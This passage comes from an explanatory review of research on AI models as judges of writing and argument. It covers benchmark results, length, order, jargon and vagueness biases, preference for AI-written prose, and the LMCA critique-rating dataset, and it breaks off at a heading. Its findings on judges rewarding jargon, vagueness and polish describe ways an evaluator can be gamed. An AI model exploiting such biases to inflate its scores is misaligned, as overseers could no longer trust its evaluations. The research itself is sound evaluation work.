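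The score-only results also appear to contain a mistake. Two quite different models, AceMath 7B and Skywork Gemma 27B, have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres and the same English average. At least one of those rows is probably wrong, so the score-only average is uncertain.

Some of the prompted models did much better than the average. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro got 69% of the English pairs right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 66%. With 1,200 pairs, a judge choosing at random would almost always score between 47% and 53%, so both models clearly did better than chance. However, o3 got only 42% of the Chinese pairs right, which is too far below half to be bad luck. Its choices seem to have followed a consistent preference that differed from the annotators'.

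Scores varied greatly between genres. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 80% on English poetry and 35% on English scripts, while AceMath got 18% on Chinese poetry and 62% on Chinese role-playing. Ying and colleagues see this as evidence that models rely on superficial signs of each genre. But the percentages imply that there were only 23 pairs of English scripts and 11 pairs of Chinese poems, so AceMath's 18% is 2 right out of 11. A judge guessing at random on 11 pairs could easily score anywhere from 20% to 80%.

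The low scores on English scripts are harder to dismiss, because 13 of the 14 prompted models scored below 50%. All the models judged the same few pairs, so some odd scripts might explain the scores. Language models might also share a preference in scripts that the annotators did not have.

### Why the same judges do well on one test and badly on another

Two of the prompted models appear in both tests, and both did worse on the English pairs of WritingPreferenceBench than on LitBench. The score of o4-mini fell from 70% to 57%, and that of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 71% to 49%. The tests used different prompts, and Fein and colleagues chose theirs for LitBench from candidates that included instructions to predict upvotes, which may have raised the scores there. But a prompt alone is unlikely to account for a drop of 22 points, so the difference in the pairs is probably the main reason.

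A judge's measured accuracy can depend heavily on which pairs of essays researchers choose. Under the normal model, a judge as good as the one in the contest, which gets 78% of random pairs right, would correctly order 96% of pairs that are two standard deviations apart in readers' opinion. It would get 81% right at one standard deviation and 57% at a fifth of a standard deviation, where guessing would get 50%.

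Pairs of AI-written texts are likely to be close in this sense. The stories on Reddit come from thousands of amateurs, and some of the losing ones have confusing plots or too many characters. The texts in WritingPreferenceBench come from 20 models, and the researchers had already removed the worst ones. The gap between scores of 2 and 3 may seem large to a trained annotator but be small compared with the gap between a good amateur story and a bad one.

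A follow-up to LitBench supports the same conclusion. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their best reward model to pick the best and worst story for each prompt. In the published version of the study, readers preferred the story the model ranked highest only about 56% of the time, although pairs from opposite ends of the ranking should have been easy to judge. The same model had scored 78% on stories written by people. In the earlier version of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the AI-written stories.

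They also tested this reward model on five sets of pairs that other researchers had collected, mostly edited drafts of AI writing. It scored 67% on one set and between 47% and 54% on the other four, so what it had learned from Reddit hardly transferred to a different kind of comparison.

The similarity of the paired texts in WritingPreferenceBench can't fully explain the other judges' lower scores, because one small reward model got 82% of the English pairs right. No judge could do that if the pairs were too similar to tell apart or the labels were mostly noise, so the texts must contain differences that the other judges missed or weighed differently. The pairs were matched for grammar and accuracy, which removed some of the easiest ways to spot a bad text. A judge that mainly detects errors would do well on a set where the texts also differed in those respects, but would lose most of its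 advantage here.

The labels may still account for some of the gap. Ying and colleagues accepted a pair when at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text. If all three annotators have a preference, at least two must agree, so this rule excludes few pairs except those with tied scores. The required one-point score gap is stricter, but three annotators will still get some pairs wrong that a few dozen readers would get right.

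All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might do better on both. Their scores would be comparable only if they judged the same pairs.

### Popular writing and good writing

LitBench measures what Reddit users upvote, and the contest measures what one blog's readers enjoy. Both are useful to predict, but they only partly reflect quality. Fein and colleagues point out that upvotes also depend on humour, an author's reputation and social dynamics on the site. When they read 50 of their own pairs, the winners often had a surprising twist or a clever punchline. A judge could do well on LitBench by learning to reward punchlines, yet be little help in choosing a quieter story.

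Even within the contest, entries could be popular in different ways. Astral Codex Ten gave a review of orgies an honourable mention because unusually many people had chosen to read and rate it, while the other honourable mentions were for high average ratings. A judge that predicts which entries people will choose to read would rank these reviews quite differently from one that predicts how much readers will like them.

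Ratings also mix enjoyment with other qualities. One reader of Astral Codex Ten said they gave at least a 7 to any review that was worth the time, and a 9 or 10 only to one that changed how they thought or gave them a reason to do something new. The first standard is about enjoyment, and the second is close to what Graham means by useful writing. Other readers presumably had different standards, and the average rating combines them.

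Haiku and Opus had somewhat different tastes too. Opus tended to prefer essays that broke with the usual form of a review or reviewed something strange, such as a friend's soul. The strangeness of the subject, as rated by another Claude model, had a correlation of 0.55 with the gap between Opus's and Haiku's rankings. Readers were closer to Haiku on unconventional form, but moderately closer to Opus on strange subjects. Philosophy bear admits a personal interest in this, since he wrote the review of the friend's soul, which Opus ranked in the top third and Haiku near the bottom quarter.

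Öman (2026), in *What is good writing?*, noticed a related split when he tried the same prompt on several models. Smaller models tended to prefer essays as art, in which the prose makes a simple idea resonate. Larger models that reason for longer gave more credit to analysis, though they still gave the prose a lot of weight. He didn't measure this systematically, but it suggests that when a prompt asks about "good writing", how much the argument counts depends on the model.

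Philosophy bear also checked whether the judges disliked bold claims. He had the essays rated for how significant and surprising their main claims were, and found that readers and models both slightly preferred essays with more ambitious ones. This is mildly reassuring, but the sample was small and he ran many such comparisons. Claude also helped him design the measures, so a blind spot in the judges might affect this check too.

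He then asked Opus to predict the contest results directly. He told it to ignore quality in the abstract, write a short assessment of how the blog's readers would react to each essay, and then score its likely success. The correlation rose to 0.82, which under the normal model means ranking about 81% of pairs correctly. The evidence that this beats the original Opus is weak. The p-value is about 0.1, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. This version was also the only one that reasoned before scoring, so any improvement might come from that.

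Philosophy bear suspects that this version is better at forecasting but worse at judging what an essay deserves. He had warned in his proposal that models told about an audience tend to aim at a caricature of it, for instance by assuming that Alexander's readers will love anything that mentions Bayesian reasoning. Something like this seems to have happened. The predicting version gave higher scores to stereotypically masculine essays, with a correlation of about 0.35, although neither the readers nor the original version of Opus showed that preference.

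One way to test his suspicion would be to find a small group whose judgement most of the blog's readers trust more than their own, and have them rate the same essays. For an essay on free buses, the group might be transport planners, who would know whether its argument was new to them. If the original Opus agreed with the group better than the readers' average did, it would have judged better than that average in some of the cases where it seemed mistaken. Philosophy bear proposes a test of this kind but has not run it.

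## Do AI judges prefer fluent text that says little?

Longer essays often contain more ideas, and experts use more technical terms than beginners. So an AI judge that gives high scores to long, technical essays could be rewarding their content or just their length and vocabulary. To find out which, researchers change one feature of a text, keep the rest as similar as they can, and see whether the judgment changes.

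In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared AI judges' preferences with people's for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites so that side effects of rewriting would not favour either one. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. The AI judges were four reward models and three prompted language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

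### Length

A judge can easily learn to favour length, because people tend to prefer thorough answers, which are usually longer than careless ones. When Bharadwaj and colleagues padded answers with redundant phrases, the judges preferred the padded version 60.1% of the time. A judge that ignored length would choose it about 50% of the time, so the preference is real but fairly modest.

Some judges prefer shorter texts. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had small open models from two families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, compare very short stories, and estimated how much a difference in length changed the probability of choosing a story. If they used natural logarithms, their figures imply that doubling a story's length made the fully trained Zephyr model about 12 percentage points more likely to call it the better one, and the fully trained OLMo-2 model about 11 points less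 likely. When asked which story was "more creative", both models favoured the longer one, by about 14 and 7 points.

Length may not be the only thing affecting these figures. Nik Khah and Bahreini cut off any story that reached a word limit, so some of the longest stories stop mid-sentence, and a judge could reasonably mark them down for it.

### Display order

Swapping the order of two texts can change a judge's choice, as it did in No More Marking's test of Claude. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked nine small language models to choose between two summaries of the same article. The more words and phrases the summaries shared, the more often a model chose by position. The larger models tended to pick the second summary and the smaller ones the first.

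Training a model to be a helpful assistant can make its judgments more sensitive to the order in which it sees two texts. Swapping the order of two stories changed OLMo-2's probability of calling one of them more creative by an average of 15 percentage points before this training and 37 afterwards. For Zephyr, the change grew from 15 points to 21. *JudgeBreak*, a benchmark for reward models and prompted judges, reports that a much stronger judge, GPT-5.4, remained sensitive to order even after automatic optimisation.

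Order bias doesn't specifically favour empty writing, but it adds the most noise when two texts are hard to tell apart. This makes it a particular problem when choosing among the best texts.

### Lists, jargon and formal notation

The judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred answers formatted as lists 89.5% of the time. The people in the study liked lists too, and the reward models chose them about as often as people did, so the figure alone doesn't show a severe bias. A list may be easier to read when the question is short and factual. The preference would be more worrying in a judge of essays, because a list can leave out the reasoning that connects its items.

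The results for jargon were different. In one pair, the plain answer says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure, and the rewritten answer says that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis." The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs, which is worse than chance.

The likely cause is the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train these reward models. When only one of the two responses contained jargon, annotators had chosen that response 54.4% of the time. They may have chosen it for the expertise that often comes with jargon, while the reward models learned to score jargon itself somewhat higher.

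That credit could be very small and still produce lopsided results on this kind of test. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference of 54.4% corresponds to a score advantage of only 0.18. But if two answers differ only in jargon, a reward model that gives jargon this advantage will score the jargon version higher every time. The test counts how often the version with a feature wins when everything else is equal, so it can't show how much real quality the feature would outweigh.

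In informal trials, mostly with Gemini and Claude models, Öman found that reasoning models rated a simple idea expressed in formal notation far above a more complex idea explained well in ordinary prose. The models also marked down analytical essays for plain language. He thinks this is a mistake, because a counterintuitive argument often needs dry prose that makes readers follow each step instead of relying on intuition.

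### AI prose against the work of famous authors

Nik Khah and Bahreini summarise several earlier studies which found that AI judges prefer their own writing. In some, judges also favoured models related to them by training data or ancestry. One of the studies, by Wataoka and colleagues (2024), suggests a reason. When a judge assigned high probabilities to the words in a text, it scored the text higher than people did, whoever had written it. A model usually assigns high probabilities to its own words, so this preference would favour its own writing even if the model didn't recognise it.

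Chakrabarty and colleagues say that models prefer their own writing to that of Nobel Prize winners. Their example compares a restaurant scene by Annie Ernaux, the 2022 laureate, with a model's version of the same scene. In the model's version, the narrator refers outright to "the precise moment when social class became visible to me", while Ernaux describes the meal and the diners' resentment. The judge chose the model's version and praised its emotional depth.

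This is only one example, but Chakrabarty and colleagues also ran a larger test. They summarized 280 paragraphs by prize-winning authors, including Ernaux and Alice Munro, and had both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet use each summary to write a new paragraph in the author's style. In a separate test, the judges compared paragraphs by prize-winning authors with imitations by creative writing students. In both tests, the researchers assumed the original was better.

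| Judge | Chose the author over an AI imitation | Chose the author over a student imitation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 47.7% |
| o1 | 25.8% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5% | 47.3% |
| o3 | 67.7% | 67.5% |
| Skywork reward model | 90.3% | 34.0% |

Favoring its own writing can't fully explain GPT-4o's result, because Claude wrote half of the AI paragraphs. If GPT-4o had always chosen its own paragraphs and been neutral about Claude's, it would have chosen the author 25% of the time. It chose the author 7.5% of the time, which means it chose the author over Claude in at most 15% of cases. Display order can't explain the result either, because each pair appeared in both orders.

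The most revealing result may be that o1 usually chose an AI imitation over the prize-winning author. It also usually chose the author over a student, so it had some ability to recognise the better writing, or at least the more famous passage. Something about the AI paragraphs seems to have outweighed whatever made it favour the author over the student.

Not every judge has this preference, since o3 and the Skywork reward model usually chose the author over the AI imitation. But a judge can do this by recognizing AI text, without being able to recognize good writing. A commercial AI detector chose the author over the AI imitation every time, but did no better than chance when the imitation was by a student. The Skywork model may also have been relying on signs of AI text, since it preferred the students to the prize-winning authors about two thirds of the time.

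The AI paragraphs used the authors' own content, so this mainly tests prose style. Ordinary readers might not always prefer the author either. *The New York Times* asked readers in a quiz to compare passages by well-known writers with versions by Claude Opus 4.5. According to *Problems with AI prose*, a LessWrong post, readers split evenly between Claude's version and an excerpt from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*. If readers like these supplied the labels, a judge that preferred the AI version half the time would look well calibrated, but one that chose it 92.5% of the time would not.

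### AI summaries and relabelled authors

Fang and colleagues tested whether judges prefer AI text in summaries, a more practical kind of writing. They selected 562 articles with human-written summaries of 95 to 105 words, and asked five models to summarise the articles in about 100 words. The judges compared the human and AI summaries in both orders, and a choice counted only if it stayed the same.

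The judges rarely chose the human summary. They chose the AI summary more often when it overlapped less with the human one. This held for every judge except the smallest. The judges even favoured summaries by a model with only 1 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), so the preference extends beyond a judge's own summaries.

Part of this pattern would appear even with unbiased judges. If two summaries are almost identical, there is little reason to choose either, and the judge's answer will often depend on the order in which they appear. More seriously, nobody rated the quality of the summaries, so although the study shows that small judges prefer AI summaries, it can't rule out that those summaries were better.

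A different experiment found no preference for AI prose. It used *Exercises in Style* (1947), in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one dull story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. They then asked 556 people and 13 language models which passage matched the style better.

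| Labels shown | People who chose the AI passage | Models that chose the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Without labels, the models were evenly split and the people slightly preferred GPT-4's passages. Labels always shifted choices towards the passage labelled as human, by 34.3 percentage points for the models and 13.7 for the people. The effect remained when Haverals and Martin changed the labels to "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human".

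So when a judge prefers AI prose, it is probably responding to features of the text, such as the explicit statement of theme in the imitation of Ernaux. If it had identified the author as an AI, its strong bias against AI authors would have counted against the prose.

The even split may not carry over to ordinary writing. Queneau's versions include a sonnet and one in mock Latin, and the judges assessed how well each text matched a style, not its overall quality. An average over 13 models could also hide some that favoured GPT-4 and others that favoured Queneau.

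Another anecdote comes from the 2026 Unslop contest for AI-written fiction. After starting to read the results, the critic Henry Oliver wrote in *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* that the work was "not slop, but it's also not especially good", and added that the same is true of much human fiction. ChatGPT rated the work very highly. Oliver doesn't report ChatGPT's ratings of any human stories, so ChatGPT may just rate fiction highly in general.

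### When human raters prefer AI essays

Human raters can favour polished AI writing too, especially if their rubric gives marks for polish. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, examined scores for 30 Korean argumentative essays, six by school students and 24 by four language models. Three undergraduates studying Korean language and literature, rather than AI judges, marked every essay on 16 criteria.

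The AI essays averaged 71.79 points out of 100 and the student essays 53.44, a gap of 18.35 points. Spelling accounted for 4.72 points of the gap and register (a level of formality suited to the genre) for 3.47, together 44.7% of it. Every rater gave every AI essay full marks for spelling, and 70 of the 72 ratings for register were also the maximum.

The AI essays led on more than surface features. They scored 2.06 points higher on sufficiency of evidence and 2.47 points higher on the completeness of their paragraphs. Without spelling and register, they would still have led by about 10 points.

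The students scored higher on natural Korean phrasing and on creativity of content, where they averaged 4.44 points and the four models between 0.56 and 2.78. But the raters agreed much less about these two qualities than about the total score. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the reliability of the three raters' average was 0.82 for the total score, 0.41 for creative content and 0.23 for natural phrasing. The raters had also helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier set came from AI models, and they guessed the source of each new essay while marking it. Some may have given credit for creativity because they thought a student had written the essay.

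The study used only six student essays, so the gap could easily be larger or smaller in another sample. But it shows how a judge trained only on human marks could learn to prefer polish. Raters can agree on spelling, so spelling produces consistent differences in the total mark, while their disagreements about creativity partly cancel out. A judge trained to predict the total would learn the effect of spelling most easily.

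### Does training give a judge a taste for predictable writing?

Assistant training makes a model's writing more predictable. If it also made the model prefer predictable writing when judging, AI judges would reward the same habits that training gives AI writers. A new model that learned to write more originally might get lower scores for it. Nik Khah and Bahreini set out to test this.

They measured predictability by having a language model read a story and recording the probability it gave to each token (a word or part of one). To avoid having a model assess its own family's style, they used the other family's base model, which had been trained only to predict text and not yet to act as an assistant. After assistant training, OLMo-2's stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token, and Zephyr's were 24% to 25% less.

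The models then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers estimated how the judge's choice depended on the difference in surprise, with length held fixed:

$$p_x = a + b\,(\text{surprise}_x - \text{surprise}_y) + c\,(\log \text{length}_x - \log \text{length}_y)$$

Here $p_x$ is the probability that the judge chooses story $x$ over story $y$. A negative $b$ means that the judge prefers the more predictable story. If training made judges prefer predictable writing, $b$ should become more negative from one stage to the next.

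The value of $b$ hardly changed. When the question was which story was better, $b$ fell from -0.057 to -0.069 for OLMo-2 and rose from 0.024 to 0.076 for Zephyr. No trained judge's estimated preference for the predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. The sample had only ten writing prompts, so the true growth could be larger. The researchers put the upper limit at about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability, and at 2.7 points for an average pair.

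This is good evidence against a large effect of training in these two families. The judges could still have favored predictable writing, because the OLMo-2 base model already favored it slightly, by about 2.6 points on an average pair.

Training changed how the judges understood the question. Before measuring preferences, Nik Khah and Bahreini checked whether each judge could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the real story.

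| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base model | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, after imitating example answers | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2, after learning from preferences | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2, final model | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, base model | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, after imitating example answers | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after learning from preferences (final) | 40% | 98% |

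Every trained judge failed when asked about creativity. Most usually gave the same letter whichever story came first. The middle Zephyr model confidently chose the scrambled words 87% of the time, perhaps because it took "creative" to mean "unusual". This is the opposite of preferring safe, predictable prose. All the judges passed when asked which story was better, even though a mistake in the prompt made it say "more better". The two models that the researchers retested with correct grammar also passed.

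An important gap in the study is that each pair contained stories from different stages of training, so a judge that seemed to like surprising stories might really have disliked something else about the later ones. The researchers tried and failed to fix this by using a single model to produce pairs that differed in predictability but not in quality. Asking the model for an improbable story didn't make its stories less predictable. Increasing the randomness of its word choices did, but damaged some of the stories. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, has not existed for centuries. A judge that marks down surprising text may therefore be correctly marking down incoherence.

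The models in both families also have only 7 billion parameters and are much weaker than those developers would now choose as judges. Larger models might interpret "creative" correctly, or they might prefer predictable prose even more strongly.

### Vague answers and empty profundity

A judge could have all these biases and still prefer an insightful essay to an empty one of the same length and polish. Of the features tested, vagueness is the closest to saying little. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, a specific answer explains that exercise reduces fat around the organs, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. A vague answer says that exercise helps with weight, supports health and improves well-being.

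Most of the vagueness questions were about research on language processing, where readers usually want specifics. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Both the reward models and the prompted judges chose the vague answer considerably more often than people did.

The researchers suggest that vague statements are harder to prove wrong, so annotators penalise them less. A reward model trained on those annotations would learn to do the same. It would score "Pike's Peak is somewhere in Colorado" above an answer that gave a more precise location but was slightly off.

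This is probably the best evidence that some judges prefer text that says little. But a specific answer isn't necessarily insightful, and the one about exercise could come from any textbook. The two versions may also have differed in accuracy, since a specific claim can be wrong in more ways.

Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, had language models rate the profoundness of sentences that sound deep but mean nothing, such as "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us." On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4 gave them an average of 3.70, while people in an earlier study gave them 2.56.

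However, GPT-4 overrated mundane and motivational sentences about as much as it overrated nonsense, and it ranked the three kinds in the same order as people did. This looks like the leniency of some AI essay graders. Showing GPT-4 one or three rated examples lowered its scores for the nonsense to about the human level. Several weaker models overrated the nonsense more than the other sentences. All of these models are now obsolete, so their ratings are weak evidence about current judges.

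Only indirect evidence supports the claim that AI judges rank work by its accuracy and prefer uninsightful writing. No published experiment seems to have kept accuracy equal and varied only how insightful the writing was. The pairs in *Beyond Correctness* were free of obvious errors, but its annotators were rating creative writing, not the value of ideas. In the Astral Codex Ten contest, the AI judges slightly preferred essays with more ambitious claims, which is evidence against the claim.

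A direct test would need pairs of essays that experts had checked for errors and matched for length and style. If the essays were about free buses, transport planners could choose pairs in which they learned something useful from one essay and already knew the argument in the other. A judge that chose the familiar essay more than half the time would prefer writing that says little, while a judge that chose each about equally often would be unable to tell them apart. The researchers could then polish the prose of the familiar essays and measure how much polish it takes for the judge to choose them over essays with a new idea.

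## Can AI judges tell a strong argument from one that only sounds strong?

School marks, upvotes and contest ratings reflect spelling, humour and the appeal of the subject as well as the quality of the argument. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) tried to measure argument quality more directly. They collected objections to positions in philosophy, politics and AI safety, and a few experts rated how well each one worked.

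They focus on conceptual questions. People can make progress on these by arguing, but there is no accessible answer to check against and no accepted method for settling them. Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question, whereas scientists can investigate whether a chemical causes cancer with experiments. Many practical problems involve both kinds of question. For example, mathematicians can prove that no voting system has a certain set of properties, but they can't prove which of those properties a voting system should have.

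### Why an argument is easier to judge than a conclusion

There is no agreed answer to whether utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, is the right moral theory. But suppose Alice defends it in an essay, and Bob objects that it breaks down when amounts of well-being are infinite. Utilitarians and their opponents can agree that his objection is sensible if Alice hasn't dealt with it, but matters little if she said she was discussing only finite cases.

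Bob could instead describe a case in which the action with the best consequences seems wrong to most people. This objection is more central to utilitarianism, but Alice can resist it more easily because it relies on intuition. Again, readers can accept this description of the objection whatever they think of the theory.

In both cases, the readers need to see Alice's essay to judge the objection, because the same objection can be devastating to one essay and irrelevant to another.

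Cooper and colleagues admit that they can't easily justify this approach in theory. They point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but that those on opposing sides often agree about which arguments are important, and that textbooks mostly teach arguments. This shows that philosophers agree about which arguments deserve attention, but they might still disagree about how well those arguments succeed. How closely the experts' own ratings match is therefore better evidence.

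### How the experts rate a critique

The dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), contains position texts, critiques that argue against them, and the experts' ratings of the critiques. The positions come from sources such as books, blogs and philosophy coursework. The 2025 version had 951 rated critiques, about half of them written by AI models. The version described in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) has 1,461 critiques of 560 positions.

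The experts score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What the experts ask |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true? |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader work out what the critique means? |
| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the argument? |
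| Single issue | Does the critique stick to one point? |
| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? |

Centrality multiplied by strength estimates how much of the position the critique refutes. Suppose the position is that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either one would make Z true. The chance of Z is then 75%. A critique that completely refutes X lowers that chance by a third, to 50%, so it has a centrality of 1/3 and a strength of 1. A critique that only halves the chance of X has the same centrality but a strength of 0.5, so the product is 1/6. The chance of Z also falls by 1/6, from 75% to 62.5%.

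Several rules in the rubric lower the score of merely plausible work. Complaining that a position ignores "nuanced complexities" counts as dead weight unless the critic names them. If someone recommends a policy because of one advantage, replying that the policy could have unnamed downsides earns a strength of 0, because anyone proposing the policy would already know that. Essay B, which says that free buses would have benefits and drawbacks, would get almost no credit as a critique of essay A.

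The rubric also separates whether a critique is correct from how much it matters to the position. A critique that corrects a trivial detail can get a perfect correctness score but an overall score near 0. If a critique makes nine bad arguments and one that refutes the position, the product of its centrality and strength should usually be the same as if it had made only the good argument, but the bad arguments lower its correctness.

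An expert takes about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short position and critique. The experts first work without seeing each other's ratings. When two ratings differ widely, the experts who gave them discuss the critique, and either can add a new rating if the other has pointed out something they missed. The dataset also keeps the original rating.

Cooper and colleagues list several weaknesses in the data. Emery Cooper rated nearly every critique, and most had no second rater in 2025. The AI-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. A judge could therefore do fairly well by recognising who wrote a critique, without following its argument. Except in some early ratings, the experts couldn't see the source of a critique, but they could often guess when an AI model had written it.

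### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that no set of purely factual premises can prove a moral conclusion, or that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". One of the positions in LMCA claims to have done it with the following argument:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

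The conclusion follows from the premises. According to this position, both premises are purely factual, since the first is about a person's belief and the second is that her beliefs are true.

According to one critique, the argument doesn't get from "is" to "ought", because premise 1 "already contains an 'ought'". Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

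The critique fails because premise 1 is only a claim about what Aunt Dahlia believes. An astronomer can accept that Aunt Dahlia believes the Moon is made of cheese without changing their mind about the Moon. In the same way, someone who thinks there are no moral obligations can agree that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie has one. The word "ought" appears in premise 1 only to describe her belief, so the premise doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything.

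A better critique attacks premise 2. The argument works only if premise 2 implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do. That is a moral claim, though it looks like a description of how well informed she is. Someone who denies that there are any moral obligations can accept premise 1 but must then reject premise 2. The same three experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

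The bad critique is easy to mistake for a good one. It opens with the same words as the good critique and reaches the same verdict, that the argument fails because it assumes something moral. It also points to a place where the word "ought" appears, while premise 2, where the assumption lies, doesn't contain the word. A reader who expects a hidden "ought" will see one in the first line and may not check whether the argument depends on it.

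Opus 4 seems to have done something similar. It noted in its reasoning that premise 1 is "grammatically descriptive", which is nearly the whole case against the critique, but then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and called this a well-known fallacy.

Opus 4 gave exactly the same scores as all three experts for centrality, clarity, dead weight and single issue, which depend on what the critique attacks and how it is written. But it gave the critique 0.9 for strength, where the experts gave 0 to 0.1, and 1 for correctness, where they gave 0 to 0.2. It correctly identified what the critique was trying to do but didn't detect that the argument failed.

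Cooper and colleagues chose this example because it was one of Opus 4's largest errors, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. But they describe it as fairly typical of how models fail, which is by reaching a wrong conclusion without much thought. Seeing worked examples made models reason more thoroughly, but this prevented only some of these failures. Newer models may well get this case right, though they may have seen the published answer.

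### Measuring errors by their size

A judge can order critiques well and still give scores far from the experts', as some of the essay graders did. In 2025, only a few of the best models had a lower squared error on the overall score than a judge that gave every critique the dataset's average score of a little over 0.3. Cooper and colleagues therefore rank the models mainly by weighted pairwise ranking error, which depends only on how a judge orders critiques of the same position.

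Suppose the expert rates critique $i$ above critique $j$, with scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, and the judge gives them scores $s_i$ and $s_j$. The judge's loss on that pair is:

$$\text{loss}_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s_i > s_j \\ \tfrac{1}{2}(r_i - r_j) & \text{if } s_i = s_j \\ r_i - r_j & \text{if } s_i < s_j \end{cases}$$

Reversing a pair that the expert rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives a loss of only 0.02, which is sensible because the expert could easily have rated them the other way round. The researchers average the losses over all the pairs for one position, then average over positions.

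The table below shows three invented critiques of essay A, which argues that free buses mostly attract walkers and cyclists and that a city should spend the money on more frequent buses instead.

| Critique of essay A | Expert | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent buses might also mostly attract walkers and cyclists | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| In a small town, the money would pay for very few extra buses | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
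| The essay doesn't engage with the complexities of urban transport | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Judge 1 reverses the top two critiques, which the expert rated 0.3 apart, and gets the other two pairs right. Its error is 0.3 divided by 3, or 0.1. Judge 2 puts the empty critique first. This misorders two pairs, with gaps of 0.8 and 0.5, so its error is 1.3 divided by 3, or about 0.43. A judge that scored at random would misorder each pair half the time, for an average error of about 0.27. Judge 2 is worse than random, although it orders the two substantive critiques correctly.

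### The results in September 2025

Cooper and colleagues tested about forty models on 856 pairs of critiques, using Emery Cooper's ratings as the standard. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 |
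| Random scores | 0.173 |

Random scores lose half of the gap on average, so a judge that got every pair wrong would have an error of about 0.346. GPT-5's error is 23% of that, so it got about 77% of the pairs right when each pair is weighted by its gap. Its unweighted accuracy was probably lower, because pairs with wide gaps are usually easier. The order of the top few models is uncertain because the margins of error are wide (0.016 for GPT-5).

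Newer and larger models generally did better than older and smaller ones from the same company. Cooper and colleagues had thought this might not happen, because companies also train models to please users and to be careful about questioning accepted ideas. Either kind of training could make a model worse at critiquing arguments, but neither seems to have cancelled out the gains in general ability.

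Letting a model use its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, made little difference. It lowered Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086, raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at 0.111. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train this mode mostly on maths and coding, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy. The prompt told every model to think step by step, even with thinking mode off, so the comparison doesn't show how a judge would do with no written reasoning.

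A small test in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026), which trains a judge on LMCA, comes closer to that comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 when it reasoned first and 0.065 when it gave only a number. Both are lower than GPT-5's error in 2025, but the tests used different sets of critiques, so the difference doesn't show how much judges have improved.

The same project found that a judge with no special training can badly overrate AI-written critiques. Among critiques that the human expert scored 0.1 or less, the model Qwen 3.6-27B gave 0.9 or more to 29% of those written by AI (about 17 of 58) and 10% of those written by people (about 4 of 42). These numbers are small, and the comparison is slightly unfair because Cooper and colleagues had deliberately added some AI-written critiques that other AI judges overrated. Even so, this is some of the most direct evidence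 that a judge can mistake a worthless argument for an excellent one, and that it does so more often when an AI model wrote the argument.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

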